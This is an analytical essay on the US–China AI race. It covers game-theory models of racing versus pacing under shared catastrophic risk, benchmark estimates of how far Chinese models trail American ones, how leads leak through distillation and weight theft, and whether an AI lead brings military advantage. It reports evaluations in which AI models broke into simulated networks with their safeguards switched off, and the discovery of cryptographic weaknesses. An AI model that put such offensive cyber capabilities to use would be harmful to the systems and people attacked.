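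They also argue that states have come to see losing control as more harmful since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments set up. Hegseth's memo of January 2026 is evidence against this. A government that considers slowness a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" is behaving like a state that sees little harm in losing control.

### Does a shared disaster cancel out?

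A formal version of the "suicide region" in the Lowy Institute's commentary appeared in December 2025. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. The first to deploy pays the deployment cost and takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both states suffer the same ruin if it isn't.

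Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, and ruin would cost each state 200. If the prize is worth *V*, the payoffs are:

- deploying first: 0.5*V* − 100 − 10
- letting the rival deploy: −100

The expected loss from ruin, 100, is in both lines and cancels out. Deploying first is therefore better whenever *V* is above 20, even if the loss from ruin were 200,000. But a state that deploys first expects to lose overall unless *V* is above 220. The range between 20 and 220 is the suicide region. At a prize of 100, for example, a state deploys and expects to lose 60, because it would otherwise expect to lose 100. The region widens as the loss from ruin grows.

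A state's belief in its own competence makes this worse. If it thinks its system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40 percent chance, it will deploy an AGI that is worth nothing, just to stop the rival from going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and notes that the people most worried about catastrophe may feel it most strongly.

The algebra is correct, but it omits the case where neither state deploys. Both states then get 0, which is better than −60 or −100. Tan excludes this case by assuming that the rival will accelerate once a race is under way. The British army memo on the Seistan railway made the same omission.

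Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much the result depends on what a state expects to happen if it holds back. Tan assumes that a state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives, so waiting is worth 0. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for a first strike would be 220, and it would rise with the destruction each side expected. The cancellation therefore describes well what happens to states that have given up on restraint, but it isn't evidence that they should give up on it.

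Tan proposes remedies that change the payoffs. One requires the first mover to post collateral, which it loses if it deploys an uncertified system. Another splits the prize between the winner and the loser. In the example above, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the prize for either state to wait as long as would be best for the two together.

### Stopping when the rival is watching

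In all three models, the players act without watching each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, the players can watch and respond. Two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still pushing the frontier forward, and it ends both firms' profits forever.

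If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends once the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) exceeds the rate at which further progress would raise a firm's profits if its rival stood still. From then on, a firm wants to stop if its rival has stopped, so either can stop first, knowing that the other will follow.

The paper's main numerical example starts beyond this point and is a trust dilemma with a large reward for cooperation. The hazard is 1 per unit of time, so a race lasts one unit on average before disaster. In multiples of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74.

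Slow detection weakens the case for stopping, because a firm that stops falls behind and stays in danger until its rival notices. With these numbers, endless racing becomes a possible equilibrium if a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to detect. That is a very long delay, since disaster usually comes after one unit. Two firms that are sure of each other's good sense can therefore cooperate with very little information about what the other is doing.

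Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops. The firms can still cooperate, but they need much better conditions than when each is sure the other is not this type. They can stop together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow.

Suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is rational at 0.09 to 1, or about 8 percent. If the rival is crazy, stopping lowers the firm's payoff from 1.18 to 0.74, a loss of 0.44. Stopping is worthwhile only if the gain when the rival is rational, multiplied by the odds, is greater than 0.44. The table applies the model's formulas to three detection times.

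| Average time to detect a stop | Weighted gain from stopping together, compared with checking on the rival first | Weighted gain from stopping first, compared with racing on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.09 | The firms may stop together or race forever |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | The firms always race |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.46 | One firm can afford to stop first |

As transparency increases, cooperation first becomes impossible and then becomes possible again. When firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, a firm that carries on while it checks runs a large risk of disaster, so it does better to stop on the agreed date and hope its rival does too. When firms learn faster, checking is less risky, so both check and neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when they learn faster still, because a rational rival will then stop almost immediately. In this example, cooperation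 is impossible when detection takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units of time.

Even instant detection cannot overcome a firm's distrust if the firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 5 percent. That figure is so low only because the danger is so extreme; with a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, it would be about 13 percent. Above the threshold for stopping first, more trust quickly makes an endless race less likely. At twice the threshold odds, two rational firms have at most a one-in-four chance of racing forever.

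A sane government would behave like the "crazy" player if it saw no danger in AI or had promised its voters never to slow down. When officials declare that speed wins "for the foreseeable future", they give a rival reason to think their government is this kind of player, which makes it rational for the rival to race.

The result on partial transparency is a reason for caution when designing an agreement, but it is narrow because it depends on the assumption that a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm that could restart would lose much less by stopping too early, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat to restart could persuade a rival to stop.

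### Slowing down without stopping

Their next paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), makes this change. It appeared in September, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace frontier development, meaning to deliberately run it below its maximum speed. In the model, each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time, while safety research advances at its own speed, *g*. There is no risk while AI capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, disaster arrives at some hazard rate, and even if the firms pause, the danger remains until safety catches up.

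The payoffs are simple if the hazard above the line is constant. Let *r* be the rate at which a firm discounts future profits, α the rate at which its own progress raises them, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Two firms that advance together at full speed see profits grow at α − β. If they start level with safety and pace along it, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but without risk. In multiples of current profit, each firm gets:

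- pacing forever: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))
- racing forever: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + hazard)

If *r* = 0.3, α − β = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 and racing is worth 1/(0.1 + hazard). The two are worth the same when the hazard is 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, that is about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster each year.

This calculation compares what the firms get if both pace with what they get if both race. Either outcome is an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by deviating on its own. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs. Below a hazard of (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. This cutoff equals the break-even point of 0.1, because a firm that races alone from the safety line always gets at least what it would get if both raced. Above a hazard of (1 − *g*)α, racing forever stops being an equilibrium, because a leader would rather slow down for a while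 even if its rival never did. The second cutoff depends on α, not just on α − β, and is 0.2 if α is 0.4 and β is 0.2.

| Hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 5 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.9 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard rises with distance from safety. A firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing, gets a payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 for racing throughout. That small difference is enough to stop a profit-maximizing firm from slowing down first.

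Firms in the example tolerate almost a 10 percent annual chance of disaster because they would lose only their future profits. If disaster also cost each firm ten times its initial annual profit, the break-even hazard would fall to about 0.05. A government that valued its citizens' lives should want to pace at much lower risks than a company would.

Better safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 0.02 and 0.04, because the firms would give up very little by pacing. But they have to start pacing early enough. If safety has already fallen far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so it races forever.

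In the final part of the paper, rivals can see a model only when its maker deploys it, a fixed time after building it. A firm can then race secretly while its rivals believe it is pacing, and by the time they find out, it has a lead it can keep. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, the firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about three years. The limit falls to about 13 months at a hazard of 0.12 and about six months at 0.11. Above 0.2, the firms can sustain pacing however long the delay is, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that nobody is watching.

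A firm can therefore gain by showing its rivals what it has built internally, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals raises the risk, but in their model a team that learns it has a close competitor can respond only by cutting corners. The later model also lets firms slow down, and information allows each firm to make its own restraint depend on the other's.

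### More players, states, and unequal disasters

Several companies build frontier models, so an assumption of two players may be too optimistic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories going through a dangerous period of rapid progress. They get through it in 18 months if they race, but in 69 if a common rule limits how much they put into research. Adding more laboratories makes each one race harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

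Trust also becomes harder to maintain as the number of rivals grows. If a company thinks each of four rivals is 90 percent likely to slow down, and they decide independently, it can be only 66 percent sure that all four will. But a government can impose a common rule on the companies in its own territory without trusting anyone abroad. Some of the pressure on American companies comes from one another, and the US government could relieve that part without an agreement with China.

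Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The main difference is in α − β, the gain when both sides advance together. Companies can all profit from better AI because the market grows. Two states that care only about military power gain little if both become equally stronger, so for them α − β is close to zero. The lower cutoff is then also close to zero, and even a small hazard is enough to make pacing an equilibrium. Racing is also an equilibrium as long as the hazard is below the higher cutoff. By this reasoning, the more purely military a rivalry is, the more it resembles a trust dilemma, though advocates of racing usually assume the opposite.

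States can also do things that the firms in these models cannot, such as bombing a data center. They may also be less patient than a single rational player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, and that what helps the ruling party may not be in the country's long-term interest. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, impatience favors racing when the hazard grows as the race goes on, because much of the danger comes later.

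Tan's result depends most on the assumption that disaster strikes everyone alike. If disaster struck only the state that deployed the system, it would no longer cancel out, and the threshold for deploying in the example would rise from 20 to 220. An older model, *To regulate or not* (2019), treats risk this way. Many possible accidents would be like this, such as a faulty system that disables its owner's weapons. They give a state a selfish reason to be careful, which the loss of control over a superintelligence, as Tan describes it, does not.

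People may not respond to that reason as strongly as the models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that fell only on the player who chose it. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind also mattered.

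## Does being first in AI give a lead that lasts?

A lead in AI can make a state safer only if it lasts long enough for the state to use it. In the formal models, the size of the lead is an assumption from which the results follow. Several groups have tried to measure the United States' actual lead over China, and their estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to almost a year. The estimates differ mostly because the groups test different skills, count different AI models, or define a lead differently.

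### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers give to many models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a statistical method from school exams that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does something similar with its own selection of tests, some of them unpublished. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that rates models, sets the weight of each benchmark by hand to reflect what people use AI for.

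Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on July 16, caused the most argument of any Chinese model this year. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), placed it on both the Epoch and the Artificial Analysis scales. The press often cites two other kinds of figure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of the gap as a percentage. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology site, reports results from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

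| Date | Chinese model | Measure | Gap to the best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | The best at each point | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01 | About 1.5 months |
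| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch index, estimated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| October 2026 | Several | Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3 percent |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3 | Arena votes | 39 points (1,488 against 1,527) |

The two rows for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the results depend on the choice of tests. On three sets of math competition problems, DeepSeek's model scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only because both were close to 100 percent. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, while a developer can choose which results to report. Developers can also train a model on problems that resemble a published test, sometimes without meaning to.

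Artificial Analysis ran into the same problem. In October it revised its index so that 60 percent of the score came from tests with private questions or answers. The best open-weight model had been 3 points behind the leader on the old index and was 12 behind on the new one. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and with an open-weight model anyone can download them. Most of the leading Chinese models are of this kind.)

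Percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", but warned that benchmarks were becoming less reliable. The best American model led by 2.7 percent in March. But a small difference in scores can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, if DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

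The 39-point gap on Arena means that users prefer the top American model's answer to Kimi K3's about 56 percent of the time. But Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 has the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out roughly nine months earlier. Since the scores don't separate those two models, they are of little use for estimating how many months Chinese companies are behind.

The gap also varies by skill. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the "commanding lead" of the United States was gone, noting that the model had beaten its American rivals at building web pages. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models ran code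 of their own choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. For a government worried about cyberattacks, this gap is more relevant than the one in web design.

All these figures cover only models that testers could access, and companies have others. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company shared it with selected partners. In July, its successor, Mythos 5, was still available only to a small number of enterprises fixing flaws in critical software, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and their government reviews models before public release, so release dates can understate both countries' progress.

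Most estimates measure how long ago the best American models were as capable as China's best model is now. A government that wants to know how long its lead will last needs a forecast of when China will match today's best American model. By extending the trends on Epoch's index, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its limited release, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14 months. The forecast relies on an estimated score for Mythos, which scaling01 derived from figures that Anthropic published on its own scale.

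As of late 2026, Chinese models seem to trail by about half a year in general ability, by more in cyber operations, and by very little in everyday chatbot tasks. The gap may be widening again. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months, with Chinese companies under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying.

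### How a lead leaks

Some critics think even the idea of a lead is misleading. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two law professors, argues that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. It says a country could "win" for good only by using a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, permanently disarm it, or threaten it with annihilation, and that anyone who has this in mind should say it openly so the public can debate it. The paper also argues that AI knowledge spreads so easily that a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its competitors too.

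The most open channel is publication. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and described it in a 2017 paper. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Open-weight models spread knowledge too. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Llama, which the American company Meta had released. Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done so well. American companies also benefit from this channel. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the American coding company Cursor had to admit that it made its own advanced model by further training a Chinese model, Kimi.

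A company can also help its rivals just by showing that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but researchers elsewhere had long suspected that letting a model compute for longer would make it more capable, and they learned from o1 that the idea was worth a large investment. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Secrecy cannot prevent this, because a company cannot sell a product without revealing that the product is possible.

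Arbel and Tokson's most important example may show less than they think. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model just two months after o1 appeared, so it had probably started developing the idea before OpenAI proved it worked. In that case, o1 was more an encouragement to DeepSeek than a head start. Either way, OpenAI's lead in reasoning models was short.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The imitator pays for the outputs but not for the research behind them. Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which together had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's V3 model also often identified itself as ChatGPT.

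It is hard to say how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Since around autumn 2025, they have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but scaling01 lists other possible reasons: following is easier than leading, developers can train toward well-known tests, and people plot only the Chinese companies whose gambles paid off. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with decades of experience in China, thinks Americans exaggerate the role of copying. He points out that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that American labs distill one another's models too. This shows that Chinese companies could make progress without distillation, but not how much of their progress came from it.

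Nobody can distill a model they cannot query, so a company can protect its lead by keeping its best model to itself or a few trusted customers. But the company then gives up revenue, and most of the country cannot use the model. This makes it hard for a government to have both a long lead in development and rapid adoption everywhere.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, even if its maker never released it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or research secrets. Citing a 2024 RAND Corporation report, Parrack adds that the leading companies are not on track to keep out state spies and would probably need help. Arbel and Tokson note that intruders have already stolen proprietary data from at least one major AI company, and that companies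 in a hurry have less time for security. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would not automatically know how to build the next one.

Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will too. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that speeding up narrows the gap. If Chinese companies can copy each advance about seven months after it appears, both countries will have it sooner if America speeds up, but the gap will stay at seven months. This roughly matches Epoch's figures, in which models improved enormously between 2023 and 2025 while Chinese ones stayed between 4 and 14 months behind.

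### Chips are harder to copy

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson themselves give two examples, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the tiny circuits on advanced chips. Reproducing either takes huge investment, a network of specialized suppliers, and practical know-how that manufacturers build up over many years, so a published paper or a clever engineer is not enough. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines, so this part of the American lead depends on an ally.

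Advanced chips give the United States a much larger advantage in computing power than in models. Parrack, of the research group Forethought, estimates the computing advantage at about nine to one, or a lead of several years, compared with a few months in research. China also struggles to make full use of the chips it has. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each, China Daily reported.

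Having fewer chips has not stopped Chinese companies from building good models. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that they were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later, Moonshot AI, a company with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The model still fell short of the best American ones, which fits SemiAnalysis's claim, but analysts had not expected China to produce a model that strong until early 2027.

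Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack estimates that if both countries had equally good AI, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers. These could look for software flaws, write code or design weapons. Benchmark scores do not reflect this advantage, because the test requires only one copy of the model.

More chips speed up research too, though not in proportion. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models, because researchers can run more experiments at once but must still wait for some results before deciding what to try next. This is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the computing power makes research twice as fast.

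The chip lead could also shrink. Graylin thinks export controls have pushed China to develop its own chips sooner, and says Chinese suppliers are one or two generations behind the best Western ones. Beijing seems to accept some short-term hardship to develop these chips. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government made its companies ask for approval to buy it, and remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that they had bought none. Even so, building chip factories takes years, while a rival can match a new model in months.

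Releasing models quickly does little to preserve a lead in chips. A country keeps that lead by building factories, power plants and data centers, and by working with the allies who make the chipmaking machines. Waiving a test before the Pentagon deploys a chatbot doesn't help with any of these. Whether the leader could use its spare computing power to slow down safely is a separate question.

### Could self-improvement widen the gap?

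The best argument that a lead of a few months could become permanent is that AI now helps to build better AI. Parrack writes that models have become more useful for AI research as they have become more capable, and that this speeds up the research. For example, models can help write the low-level code that determines how efficiently chips run a model. Researchers test each new idea with a series of experiments, and better code makes these experiments faster and cheaper.

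Such a speed-up could widen a small lead. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind and both sides advance at the same pace until American AI doubles the pace of American research, while Chinese research continues as before. A year later, the Americans have made two years' progress at the old pace and the Chinese have made one, so the gap has grown from six months' worth of progress to 18.

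This assumes that Chinese companies never get the same speed-up. But if the speed-up comes from having sufficiently capable models, they will get it too when their own models reach that level, six months after the Americans. Self-improvement then doubles the gap in ability, because the leader makes twice as much progress in six months, but the Chinese companies are still six months behind.

For the delay to grow, the follower would have to advance more slowly even with equally good models, which a shortage of chips could cause. Parrack estimates that research that takes an American lab a year would take its Chinese counterpart about 23 months. But American companies have had more chips for years and, according to Epoch's figures, the delay did not keep growing, probably because leaks helped Chinese companies about as much as the shortage of chips slowed them. This could change if companies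 start keeping their best research models to themselves, or if AI does more of the research, since the number of AI researchers a lab has would then depend on its chips.

Several things would limit this process. Arbel and Tokson expect returns to diminish, as they usually do in technology. Researchers have found that a model improves by roughly equal steps each time its developers multiply the computing power behind it, so steady progress requires ever larger investments. An AI researcher may have a good idea in seconds, but it still has to wait for a training run to find out whether the idea works. Electricity is another bottleneck, and one where China is stronger. (Arbel and Tokson write that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. It was really about a third as much, but that was still many times what the United States added.)

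They also predict that rivals will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. The arithmetic supports only the weaker claim that rivals would stop falling further behind. For rivals to catch up, the leader would have to hit one of these limits first, or rivals would have to steal its work.

It is too early to say whether AI-assisted research is widening the gap between the United States and China, and the evidence so far is mixed. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's models were gaining 18 to 25 points a year on Epoch's index, depending on whether Mythos Preview is counted, compared with about 14 for Moonshot AI's and 16 for those of Z.ai, another Chinese company. But OpenAI's were gaining only about 14. Chinese researchers also had some of the same help from AI already, since Kimi K3 ranked alongside Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a test of writing efficient code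 for chips when it came out. Still, the possibility of a widening gap is serious enough that a government should not assume the old delay of about seven months will continue.

### What happened to earlier pioneers

Business researchers have studied for decades whether being first helps a company. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, describes three ways a pioneer can protect its position. It can stay ahead in technology through experience, patents and secrets, buy up scarce resources before its rivals do, and win customers who would find it difficult or expensive to switch. Economists often add network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone does.

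| Mechanism | Does it protect a leader in AI? |
|---|---|
| Experience, patents and secrets | Only for months so far, though AI that speeds up research could change this |
| Control of scarce resources | Yes, for advanced chips, the machines that make them, and sites with enough power |
| Switching costs | Weakly: Graylin says the most popular model among Cursor's users changed nearly every month in 2025 |
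| Network effects | Weakly: a chatbot is no more useful to one person because a neighbor uses it |

Lieberman and Montgomery also described the advantages of coming later. Followers can copy the pioneer's research, wait to see which technology customers want, and exploit a change that the pioneer is too attached to its existing methods to notice. But Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues, who studied 48 product innovations in 1981, found that imitators still spent on average about 65 percent as much money and 70 percent as much time as the innovator. This fits AI fairly well, since Chinese companies spend heavily and still take months to match an American advance.

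Earlier studies had made pioneers look very successful, partly because they relied on data from companies that still existed. This left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt, and a surviving company could easily believe it had been first when it hadn't. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis avoided these problems in *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993) by using reports written at the time. They traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed and that pioneers still led the market in only 11 percent of categories. Companies that took the lead early in a market's growth did much better, though they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

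In *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage* (2005), Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla explained that a pioneer has the best chance of a lasting advantage when both the technology and the market change slowly. When both change quickly, newcomers keep arriving with something better, and a pioneer needs a great deal of money to survive. AI is a very clear case of rapid change.

Customers are already moving to followers. In the 30 days to early October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. Price explains much of this. Graylin says the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year cost about a tenth as much as American ones. Brookings, a Washington research organization, compares the shift to earlier ones in cars and consumer electronics, where Chinese companies took customers from once-dominant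 American firms.

A company can lose customers without losing its technological lead, though, and a country can keep a lead even when no single company does. OpenAI overtook Google, and since then the top American companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, which fits the pattern Golder and Tellis found. Yet on Epoch's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

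## Would a lead in AI give military superiority?

A six-month lead in AI would be long enough if the leading state could use it to defeat or disarm its rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his case for racing on a similar idea in his essays *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his prediction that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", with the survival of the free world at stake.

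In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies use a lead in AI, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they cooperated. He now wants companies to pace frontier AI development.

A state might get enough help from AI to win a war over an island or a border province and still be unable to impose its will on a rival with nuclear weapons, because that requires much more power.

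### From better models to stronger forces

The evidence is strongest for cyber operations. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulation without human help in every completed run. Its network had stronger security, and the designers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

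GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful hack of a network took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In the tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

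An intelligence agency with an AI model that can hack could attempt far more break-ins than its human experts have time for. Whether this would help win a war depends on the other side's cyber capabilities, a question James Fearon discusses in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. If only one side could find every intruder in its own systems and disable the enemy's communications, its conventional forces might become much stronger for a while. If both sides have good cyber tools, neither can be sure its own equipment will work in a war, which is a mild reason not to start one.

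News of another strategic capability came in the same week. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

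*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. It also reports that the Trump administration had asked them to pause this work, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. The NSA has disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

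This is better evidence than any benchmark score that frontier models can affect the balance of power, since a state that can read its rivals' messages has a real advantage. But American banks and agencies rely on internet cryptography too, so a weakness that helps the United States spy also leaves it exposed. Secrecy also can't stop someone else from discovering the same mathematics. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), points out that the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before others published it. If the reports of a pause are right, American officials wanted everyone to adopt new cryptography faster and the companies to do this research more slowly.

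AI might also speed up weapons research. Pruet and colleagues imagine a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science of finding it would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected it to be when the submarine retired. However, Pruet and colleagues say there are still very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. The weaknesses in cryptography show that models can help make militarily useful discoveries in mathematics, which doesn't require ships or test ranges, but a submarine detector has to work at sea.

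Fearon points out that even a brilliant idea for a drone swarm still has to be built, which takes factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions. An armed force then has to learn to use the result, he adds. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that absorbing AI matters more than the technology itself. He compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

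Intelligence work should benefit sooner. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. AI could work through the backlog without any new satellites, so a rival might not notice the change.

Automated forces would be easier to notice. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russia, so an early lead can decide who controls a piece of territory. Fearon worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will favor defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength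 depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. If so, China's factories could make up for much of America's lead in models.

### How far ahead is far enough?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing overlook how capable the leader's rivals would be. If AI systems came in numbered levels of ability, a state may need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15 to have a decisive advantage. Advocates seem to assume instead that some level *N* would give a decisive advantage over everyone below it, including a rival at level *N* − 1. A modern destroyer could sink Nelson's whole fleet, but it has no such advantage over a destroyer that another navy launched six months earlier.

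If China stays about half a year behind the United States in AI, its armed forces will have AI nearly as good as America's. Forecasts about superintelligence often make the mistake of comparing it only with today's armed forces, which it may overwhelm.

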